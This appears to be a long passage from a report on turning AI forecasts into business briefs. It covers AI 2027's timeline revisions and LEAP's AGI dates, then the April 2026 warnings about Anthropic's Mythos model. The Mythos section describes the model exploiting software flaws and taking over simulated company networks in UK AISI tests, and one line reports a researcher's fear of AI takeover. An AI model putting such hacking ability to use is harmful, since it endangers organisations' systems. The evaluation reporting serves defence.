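The year in the title was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely, though many readers took it to mean that they were confident about 2027. Their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), were later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 as 2028 and that of a co-author, Eli Lifland, as 2031. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as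 top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 47% thinly over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, yet there is an 80% chance that AGI doesn't arrive that year. The running total doesn't pass 50% until 2030. AI forecasts often have this shape because AGI could arrive decades later than expected but can't arrive before today.

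In the launch post *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander described the scenario as roughly 80th-percentile fast, meaning that about one future in five would move at least that quickly. In November 2025, the AI 2027 team added a note about the mode and the medians to the website.

The press still misreported the revised dates. In January 2026, after the group published a new model, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and superintelligence in 2034. A reader would conclude that the forecast had slipped by about seven years. But 2027 was a most likely year, and the new dates came from running the model on the website's default settings, which were Lifland's, not Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had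 slipped by less than three years, from 2028 to December 2030.

The authors admit they hadn't prominently reported their old medians or new modes. An analyst who copies a year from any forecast should check whether it is a median or a mode, because "expect" can mean either.

### A curve that reaches infinity

Readers could also fairly ask how good the model behind the story was. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the part that predicted a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and as cheaply. (titotal, a computational physicist, later persuaded the LEAP team to correct its own report.)

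One version of the model extends a measurement by METR, the testing organisation. METR's "time horizon" is the length of software task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, here 80%, with length measured by how long skilled people need for the task. The model started with a time horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and used a first doubling time of 4.5 months. In the faster of its two main variants, which had about 40% of the weight, each doubling then took 10% less time than the one before.

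Shrinking doublings add up to a fixed total:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The modelled time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. titotal pointed out that, under this model, an AI able to do only a nanosecond's work in 2025 would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029, even if that required completing tasks a trillion years long. A Reddit user cut the starting value in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

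A curve like this can be a fair approximation over a short period, as titotal acknowledged. But the authors had given little evidence for this one, and had treated the 10% as if they knew it exactly. Lifland checked the critique before publication and accepted parts of it. By then Lifland had already revised the model. The revision moved this version's median from 2027 to 2029, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2052, according to the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). Forecasters at FutureSearch, who had also contributed to the original research, expected superhuman coding later still, with a median of 2033, according to Schwarz's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*.

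An analyst who can't read the code can still ask the modeller to change an input that should affect the forecast date. If the date barely changes, it depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, and the brief should describe the date as an assumption.

### Later, then earlier

The authors have published their changes of mind unusually openly.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
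|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The dates in the last row are approximate. They are the January dates minus a year and a half, which is how far both medians moved according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group had seen AI's coding ability improve faster than it expected. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, to lower his estimate of the time horizon required for automating programming from three years to one.

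In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, in which they moved their dates slightly earlier and said they felt somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating to automated coding from time horizons, from company revenue and from the speed-up programmers get from AI gave nearly the same answer each time. This agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs to all three extrapolations.

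The confidence lasted less than three months. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In the November update, the group also gave a 35–65% chance that AGI, by their definition, would arrive before 2028.

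Their main reason was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

Other people also revised their dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now sees a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, worries that some people are overreacting, and thinks many should have changed their minds months earlier. These experts were reacting largely to the same METR report, but an executive who hears that several of them have moved their dates may treat each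 change as independent evidence.

Some news coverage has again reduced the change to a single year. The headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), in Defense One, was that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". That gives the early end of a range without a probability.

Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance before 2028 on that assumption, and sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is about 38%.

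### LEAP's date

Between the April and August revisions, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave a much later date. The institute surveyed the panel for Wave 8 from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

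The institute's summary gives 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert thought that assumption 80% likely, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is the chance under that assumption multiplied by 80%.

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% halfway between the 2050 and 2065 rows, so the median date is about 2057, not 2050. This is approximate because it relies on multiplying medians, as with LEAP's other conditional forecasts. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

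### How much the definitions explain

The leaders of AI laboratories gave earlier dates in the autumn. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). In November, another co-founder, Shane Legg, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

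| Forecast | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | AI that can do the mental tasks a typical person can | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human mental abilities | Within two to three years |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
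| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |

Definitions account for some of this spread, because the same person gives different dates for different milestones. In January 2026, Lifland expected AI to automate programming by early 2032 and AGI by January 2035, three years later. Kokotajlo's dates for the two milestones were about one year apart. The two forecasters differed by four years on AGI even though they used the same definition.

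The word "every" makes LEAP's definition demanding in an unusual way. An AI that outperformed professionals in 99 of 100 occupations would not qualify. LEAP's date is also for a panel vote, which might come some time after AGI itself.

Even so, differing definitions can't explain most of the gap between LEAP and the others. The AI Futures Project requires AI to match top experts, arguably a higher standard than LEAP's, yet expects this decades sooner than LEAP's experts expect AI to meet theirs. Hassabis has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which hardly any professional could do. These forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and LEAP's experts also answered six months before the METR report.

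Vague definitions make a forecast hard to check. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the prediction more precisely before assessing it, and then gave it about a 6% chance.

A company also has to distinguish what AI can do from what businesses use it for. A forecast by Alexander, quoted by readers of Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. But in Alexander's central scenario, it might take up to another ten years before AI is doing half of those jobs. The date when AI is doing the work may matter more to an employer.

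### How short-term forecasts have fared

Forecasts for 2050 can't be checked yet, but many for 2025 and 2026 now can. Most of those about AI's abilities predicted slower progress than occurred.

In Wave 8, LEAP asked respondents to predict the longest 80% time horizon any AI would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

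The same experts gave a 50% chance that AI would reach a time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters gave the same chance by 2028. Yet according to *METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, and its newer figures show faster growth. At the original rate, going from 1.5 hours to eight would take about 17 months, until autumn 2027. The experts must have expected growth to fall below even that rate. It still might, but so far growth has sped up.

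Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of such forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. That is some reason to take the dates from Hassabis and Legg seriously despite their stake in the subject, though a small error on a six-month forecast doesn't show that anyone can predict AGI.

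The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

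The forecasting errors went in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI scored 74.5% on a standard coding test by mid-2025, where they had predicted 85%. They estimated that measurable progress overall was about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and later revised that estimate to 75%. Most forecasters were right that AI would not have had large effects on GDP or employment by now.

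A single percentage for the "pace" of AI hides choices about what to count. An article on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI had sped up research by only 17% as much as AI 2027 had predicted for that date. The team replied that revenue had since moved ahead of the scenario. By August the team estimated that progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and in November it judged that the research speed-up, which had lagged, was five months ahead.

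### What a story adds, and what it distorts

*AI 2027* presents its forecast as a story rather than a table of probabilities, which hardly anyone would have read. Shapira found that managers tend to build scenarios rather than estimate odds, so a story suits them. A story also shows how one event might lead to another, and the authors say that writing out the whole scenario made them notice questions they had missed. The concrete details later allowed them and their critics to grade the predictions.

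The same details make the story less likely to come true. In the interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are worth working through even when a particular one is improbable. If a story contains ten developments, each 90% likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty, it is about 12%.

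Readers tend to judge a detailed scenario more probable than the broader outcome it leads to. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The second event can't be more probable, because it is one of the ways the first could happen. Yet the second group's estimate was about three times as high, because the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension.

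An executive who has just read about OpenBrain may make the same mistake. The remedy is to separate the outcome that matters to the company from the plot. A retailer deciding whether to automate its accounts doesn't need an opinion on whether China will merge its AI laboratories. *AI 2027* predicted that merger for mid-2026, and it didn't happen. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that Kokotajlo's technical predictions have generally held up, while his political and cultural ones mostly haven't. An analyst who borrows from such a story should therefore be especially wary of its political and cultural predictions.

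Scenarios of this kind can influence investors. In February 2026, Citrini Research, which sells investment research, published a memo written as though from 2028. It looked back on an economic crisis in which AI had replaced office workers and their lost wages had cut consumer spending. The firm presented the memo as a scenario, not a prediction. News reports linked it to a fall in the shares of software and payments companies when the markets next opened.

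Investors had other news to react to that day, so the size of the memo's effect is uncertain. If it did move prices, investors may have learned something by following a chain of consequences they had not thought through before, or the story may have seemed more probable just because it was easy to picture. These explanations call for opposite responses, and it isn't possible to tell from share prices alone which is right.

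A brief can use a story safely if the story is a few lines long, has a probability beside it, and comes with a second story in which AI develops more slowly. Picturing two futures should make it harder for the executive to mistake either one for the forecast.

### One contract and one building

An executive needs to know the chance that a defined event happens before a date that matters to the company's plans, rather than a single forecast year. It also helps to know how long the company would need to change course, since six months' warning is too short if finding another supplier takes nine. Recent revisions to the forecast belong in the brief because they show how quickly the figure may go out of date.

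Take the payments contract from the first section, and suppose it runs for three years. LEAP and the AI Futures Project disagree enormously about AGI by the end of 2029, but the contract hardly depends on it. Even at METR's old rate, time horizons would double about five times in 36 months, a 35-fold increase. The statement could read:

> The contract would run from January 2027 to December 2029. We expect much better products to be on sale before it ends. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling at least every seven months. We have low confidence in how far this applies to payments, because the tests cover only software. Changing supplier would take us six months. We recommend signing only if we can leave after the first year.

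Suppose instead that the company is considering building an accounts and customer service centre that costs $30 million, opens in 2029 and saves $5 million a year compared with renting. Over ten years it saves $50 million, a gain of $20 million. If AI takes over the work and the centre closes after two years, it saves only $10 million and the company loses $20 million. If these are the only possible outcomes, and ignoring interest and resale, the company breaks even on average when the probability of early closure is 50%.

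Here both the long-range forecasts and the delay between AI being able to do the work and the company using it matter. An executive might give a 65% chance of AGI before 2028, the top of the AI Futures Project's range, and an even chance that the company would then have emptied the centre by 2031. The chance of an empty centre by 2031 is then about 33%, plus a little for AGI that arrives slightly later, so even this executive could reasonably build. The executive's view of how fast the company adopts new technology affects the answer as much as the date of AGI does.

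> The centre would open in 2029 and must stay in use until 2035 to repay its cost. Forecasters disagree about when AI could do nearly all of the centre's work. One large expert panel's answers in spring 2026 imply about a 20% chance by 2039. A small group that expects faster progress gave 35–65% before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. That group moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Companies may take years to adopt what AI can do. Building makes sense if the chance of closing within two years is below 50%, and we estimate that chance at 5% to 35%. We recommend building half the centre now and deciding on the rest in 2028.

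The 5% to 35% is the invented team's own judgement, and the executive should feel free to challenge it. The date on the brief also matters, because in January 2026 the same small group had medians of December 2030 and January 2035. An analyst who wrote the paragraph then and never updated it would have given the executive a much less alarming picture of the fast end of the range.

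## The Mythos warnings of April 2026: from a test result to instructions for boards

In April 2026, a warning about the AI model Mythos reached the heads of the largest American banks on the day its developer announced the model. An open letter to British business leaders followed eight days later. The people giving these warnings had less time than AGI forecasters, who usually have months to revise a date, but they had firmer evidence, because the ability they were warning about already existed and others could test it. They still had to work out what a chief executive should do about it.

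On 7 April the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that turned out to be very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

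Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangers, expected rivals to release comparable models in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

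### A meeting with few named witnesses

The same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met bank chiefs at the Treasury. Most of the public details come from Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) and a Reuters story that Claims Journal published as *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

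One official, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett, confirmed the meeting on the record. He told Fox News that the bankers were already in town and that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with them. The list of banks present (Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs) comes from unnamed people. Unnamed people also gave the most specific account of the purpose, saying it was to make sure that banks were defending themselves against Mythos and similar models. The Fed declined to comment and the Treasury didn't respond. Neither report describes what evidence the officials presented or exactly what they told the banks to do.

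Hassett also said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model's release "until our officials have figured everything out". An executive who heard only this would think the government had delayed a launch. But Graham told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available.

Officials in other countries reacted within days. A spokesperson for Canada's Finance Ministry confirmed that the ministry and the Bank of Canada had discussed the model with bank executives on 10 April. Bloomberg also cited a Telegraph report that the Bank of England planned a similar meeting.

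### What the British testers found

Not everyone accepted Anthropic's claims, and governments wanted independent verification, according to *That Mythos moment* by the British law firm Stephenson Harwood. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had been testing the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. It reported its results for Mythos in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

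In short exercises, the model had to find and use weaknesses in a target system. It succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert-level exercises, which no model had completed before April 2025. In a longer test, AISI gave the model access to a simulated company network and directed it to take over all of it. This required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

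Because the model made only ten attempts, its three successes are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. No one was defending the network, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not "say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

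### The ministers' letter as a brief

On 15 April, Britain's technology secretary and security minister wrote to the country's business leaders. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) explained that the most serious attacks had long depended on a few highly skilled criminals, and that AI models were becoming able to do the same work. They reported that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had tested before, and that the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

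The table below sets the letter against the six parts of a complete claim from the first section.

| Part of the claim | What the ministers wrote |
|---|---|
| Event | Criminals will target "ordinary companies, of every size" |
| Date | AI abilities may increase rapidly "over the next year"; no date for attacks |
| Condition | None |
| Severity | None |
| Probability | None |
| Strength of evidence | AISI's tests, with none of their limits |

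The most serious gap is probably that the ministers did not mention that Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, so a reader could easily assume that criminals were already using it. To be accurate, they should have said that the danger to most companies depended on when attackers obtained a similar model, and that Anthropic expected rivals to have one in six to 18 months.

The comparison is fair, because AISI found that the model completed six more steps out of 32 and achieved the first complete takeovers. "Substantially" may even be too weak. AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which completed the same takeover in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulation that the first version had failed to complete. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that Anthropic's partners had received the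 newer version on 7 April. The ministers were therefore describing a weaker model than the one already in use.

The trend figure is harder to defend. AISI's later post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that its estimates tracked the doubling of an 80% time horizon, like METR's but for certain hacking tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon, for example, was about 16 minutes. A later model with a horizon of 32 minutes would not necessarily mean that companies will suffer twice as many attacks or lose twice as much money.

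AISI's estimate in February was also 4.7 months, not four. The difference sounds trivial, but it compounds:

| Doubling time | Growth in task length over a year |
|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI's estimate of November 2025) | 2.8-fold |
| 4.7 months (AISI's estimate of February 2026) | 5.9-fold |
| 4 months (the ministers' letter) | 8-fold |

Kendall and Jarvis did not explain where the four-month figure came from. It may reflect the results for Mythos, which did better than the February trend predicted. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate measurements of software tasks, or four months with Mythos included. Four months is therefore within the range of reasonable estimates, but the ministers presented it as AISI's finding and did not give a range.

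"Compared to every 8 months previously" is also misleading because it implies that progress sped up suddenly over the winter. AISI's February estimate covered the whole period since late 2024, much of which had passed before it made the November estimate, so the change was partly a revision of its view of past progress. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* had also said only that performance in "some areas" was doubling every eight months.

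AISI warned that its curve was not a prediction. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could no longer show the model's limits. AISI could not tell whether the latest models were the start of a faster trend or a single jump. Kendall and Jarvis, however, had written that "the trajectory is clear". Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* repeated the doubling figure, again without saying what had doubled.

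### Old advice for a new threat

The ministers, Kendall and Jarvis, asked boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting if they hadn't done so recently, and to rehearse their response to a serious attack. They asked companies to obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections such as up-to-date software. They also asked companies to follow the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and sign up for its free Early Warning service. They said these were "the same cyber hygiene measures recommended for traditional cyber threats".

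This makes the lack of a probability matter less. A free warning service is worth having at almost any level of risk, and a director who thinks Mythos is a publicity stunt should still want the company's software to be up to date. But a board deciding whether to spend £20 million replacing old computer systems needs a probability and a likely loss, and the letter doesn't help it estimate either. The ministers said certified organisations were "significantly less likely" to suffer a damaging incident, but didn't say how much a certificate reduces the risk.

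A sceptical director could also fairly ask what had changed, if the advice had not. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a memo the American law firm sent to clients on the same day, gave a better answer. It predicted that Anthropic's partners would find many more serious flaws, that software makers would issue more fixes, and that their customers would have to install these quickly. The memo said that "none of these recommended measures is new", but a company that took a month to install fixes would now be taking a bigger risk.

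On 21 April, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, sent operators of essential services a letter from one of its directors, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026). Black told them to assess the risk and act "in line with your security duties". He called Mythos "incrementally more capable" than earlier models at exploiting flaws, where the ministers had written "substantially" about the same AISI results. Both words have some basis, because AISI had reported continued improvement in the short exercises and significant improvement in the long simulation. But in the next sentence Black called the result "a clear escalation". A telecoms executive who received both letters within a week would have learned more from "three takeovers in ten attempts, where earlier models had none".

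| Warning | Audience | Main claim | Requested action | Check on progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury meeting, 7 April | Heads of the largest US banks | Mythos and similar models put banks at risk | Defend their systems, according to unnamed sources | Not public |
| Kendall and Jarvis, 15 April | All UK business leaders | AI is doing work that once required rare skill | Board discussion, basic certificate, NCSC advice and warnings | None |
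| Sullivan & Cromwell, 15 April | Its corporate clients | Attackers may exploit unknown flaws before companies can repair them | Faster updates, supplier checks, tighter access, better detection | None |
| Black, 21 April | Operators of essential services | AI will increase the scale and speed of attacks | Assess the risk and meet existing legal duties | Ofcom will ask about progress |

The four warnings drew on two known sources of evidence, Anthropic's tests and AISI's, though an executive who received several of them might have counted each as separate evidence. Sullivan & Cromwell cited Anthropic's statements and news reports of the bank meeting as reasons to act. But the officials at that meeting were responding to Anthropic's model, and the firm assumed that the meeting "undoubtedly" grew out of Anthropic's talks with the government. Black relied on AISI and on the ministers, who had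 also relied on AISI.

### Rewriting the warning for one company

An analyst at an invented British retailer could have turned the warnings into something a board could decide on. The company's figures below are made up:

> In three of ten government tests, a new AI model took over a simulated company network that nobody was defending. We do not know whether it could get past defences like ours. Its developer has restricted access, but expects rivals to have similar models between October 2026 and October 2027. We put the chance of an attack that closes our warehouses for a week at 3% a year today, and at 4% to 8% once criminals have such a model. Our confidence is low, because nobody has tested these models against live defences. Such an attack would cost us about £10 million. We recommend spending £150,000 a year to install urgent software updates in seven days instead of the current 30.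 This pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by 1.5 percentage points, and we expect a reduction of about two points once criminals have such a model. The head of IT will report our installation times in July.

The break-even figure is 1.5 percentage points (£150,000 ÷ £10 million). The board should challenge the estimate of two points, because the recommendation depends on it. If the true figure is one point, the company spends £150,000 to avoid an average loss of £100,000. The board could also argue for waiting, because the benefit is smaller now than it will be when criminals catch up. But the company would need time to hire and train staff, and it might not learn that criminals had caught up until they attacked.

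### Was it marketing?

Some critics thought the warnings were exaggerated. In *Mythos or mirage*, a post on the blog of the security firm Airbus Protect, Jowers (2026) urged security teams to "look past the marketing". In *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, Quinn emphasised that AISI could not say whether the model threatened well-defended systems. Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on many tests, and that no catastrophe had followed its release.

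Anthropic stood to gain from the warnings, because a model that is too dangerous to release sounds like a very good model, and partners would have to pay for it once their free use ran out. The company was also in court with the US government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that Powell's presence showed the bank meeting was about the financial system and had nothing to do with that dispute. A board can't judge from any of this whether Anthropic's claims were true. Security firms such as Airbus Protect have commercial interests too.

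In June, Epoch AI tried to settle the matter by gathering the public evidence. It reached different conclusions about two skills that attackers need. The first is writing code that exploits a known flaw. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some critics had compared GPT-5.5 with the earlier, weaker version of Mythos, and were right about that version.

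The critics have a stronger case on the other skill, finding flaws in the first place. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. These increases are weaker evidence for Anthropic than they look, because the company had offered its partners and other participants up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software that had already been through several AI scanners, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

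Epoch AI concluded that the abilities weren't just "hype", and that companies would have to install software fixes much faster if such models became widely available. The ministers' advice is sound on either reading. The case for their urgency depends more on how soon criminals could get comparable models, which neither the ministers nor Black discussed.

### Whether the attacks came

Kendall and Jarvis gave no date or number of attacks, so nobody can mark their warning right or wrong. Officials were more specific later. In June the NCSC forecast that attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across essential services, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. In November it called it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malicious software in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure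 by 2028. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.)

On the government's yardstick, "likely" means about 55–75% and "highly likely" about 80–90%. The two forecasts describe different events. Only attacks at scale would fulfil the June forecast, while a single attack would fulfil the November one. The higher probability therefore doesn't show that the danger grew over the summer, though an executive could read it that way. The Associated Press report of the November forecast says that Britain "will likely face" such attacks, but its ABC News headline, *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), leaves out "likely".

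The official count of serious attacks fell in the year to August 2026. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks that year and rated 80 incidents "nationally significant", according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026). *UK Facing 4 Major Cyber-Attacks Each Week, Warns NCSC* (Quinn) gives the count as 204 the year before and 89 the year before that. The published figures do not explain the fall. The fall is weak evidence that the warning was wrong and doesn't show that the warning worked, because only about four and a half months of the latest year came after the ministers' letter, and the count doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that did not.

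On 3 November, officials said that software makers were repairing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, affecting organisations in several sectors. Both statements can be true if attackers were mostly using AI on old weaknesses, and the NCSC did say that none of the weaknesses was new.

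*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives no number for the rise, and the NCSC does not seem to have published one. Cheap, openly available models and illegally resold access to others helped the attackers. AISI had found earlier that the best openly available models were four to seven months behind the leading ones at hacking. If that gap held, attackers could have had the abilities of Mythos Preview by about August to November. But there is no public evidence that the autumn's attacks required those abilities, and the NCSC's account suggests that many didn't.

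So some of what the ministers feared has begun, though its scale is unknown. Their advice has held up better than their omission of any probability. The NCSC said that good basic security could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Sullivan & Cromwell's prediction also came true. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. By November, large technology companies were repairing hundreds of flaws in a single update.

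### Whether the boards acted

Nobody appears to have measured how many boards discussed cyber risk because of the April letter. The closest evidence comes from surveys on other questions, and much of it is American.

In *Boards confident on cybersecurity, AI oversight, but tech changes outpace readiness*, Geller (2026) reports a survey in which boards were confident about their oversight of cyber security and AI, though nearly half of directors thought board members needed expertise in cyber security. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) covered about 600 directors of US public companies. Only 27% rated specialised expertise, such as knowledge of AI or cyber security, as very important in their next board member, while 81% rated fit with the board's culture as very important.

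In a survey covered by Hinton (2026), *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, between 15% and 19% of security chiefs, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable for AI governance. At such a company, there may be no obvious person to act on a letter asking the board to take AI threats seriously. In Britain, seven months after the letter, the NCSC still thought that firms needed to improve their basic security (Woollacott, 2026, *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*). Later that month, *‘Idealistic but passive’ boards putting firms at greater risk of cyber attack* (Shepherd, 2026) covered a report that also criticised boards.

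These findings don't show that the letter failed. Boards might have been even more passive without it, and none of the surveys compared companies that had read it with companies that hadn't. Ministers had also written to the heads of leading businesses the previous October, so even a clear improvement after April would be hard to attribute to the second letter. (Research on whether alarm makes people act at all belongs to the next case.)

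The government could have found out more easily. Complying with two of its three requests leaves a record, because companies have to apply for a Cyber Essentials certificate and register for Early Warning. Officials could compare the monthly numbers of applications and registrations before and after 15 April with those for the same months in 2025. Of the four warnings, only Ofcom's letter included a promise to ask recipients later what they had done, and Ofcom's findings don't seem to be public.

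## Extinction warnings, 2023 to 2026: what alarm does to readers

The ministers who wrote to British boards in April 2026 suggested several actions but gave no probability. People who warn that AI could end humanity have sometimes given a frightening probability to readers who run hotels or haulage firms and can do little with it. Their warnings have become more specific since 2023, which makes them more useful to an analyst but easier to misstate.

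### One sentence in 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories wanted the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), they also included the three most cited living AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever.

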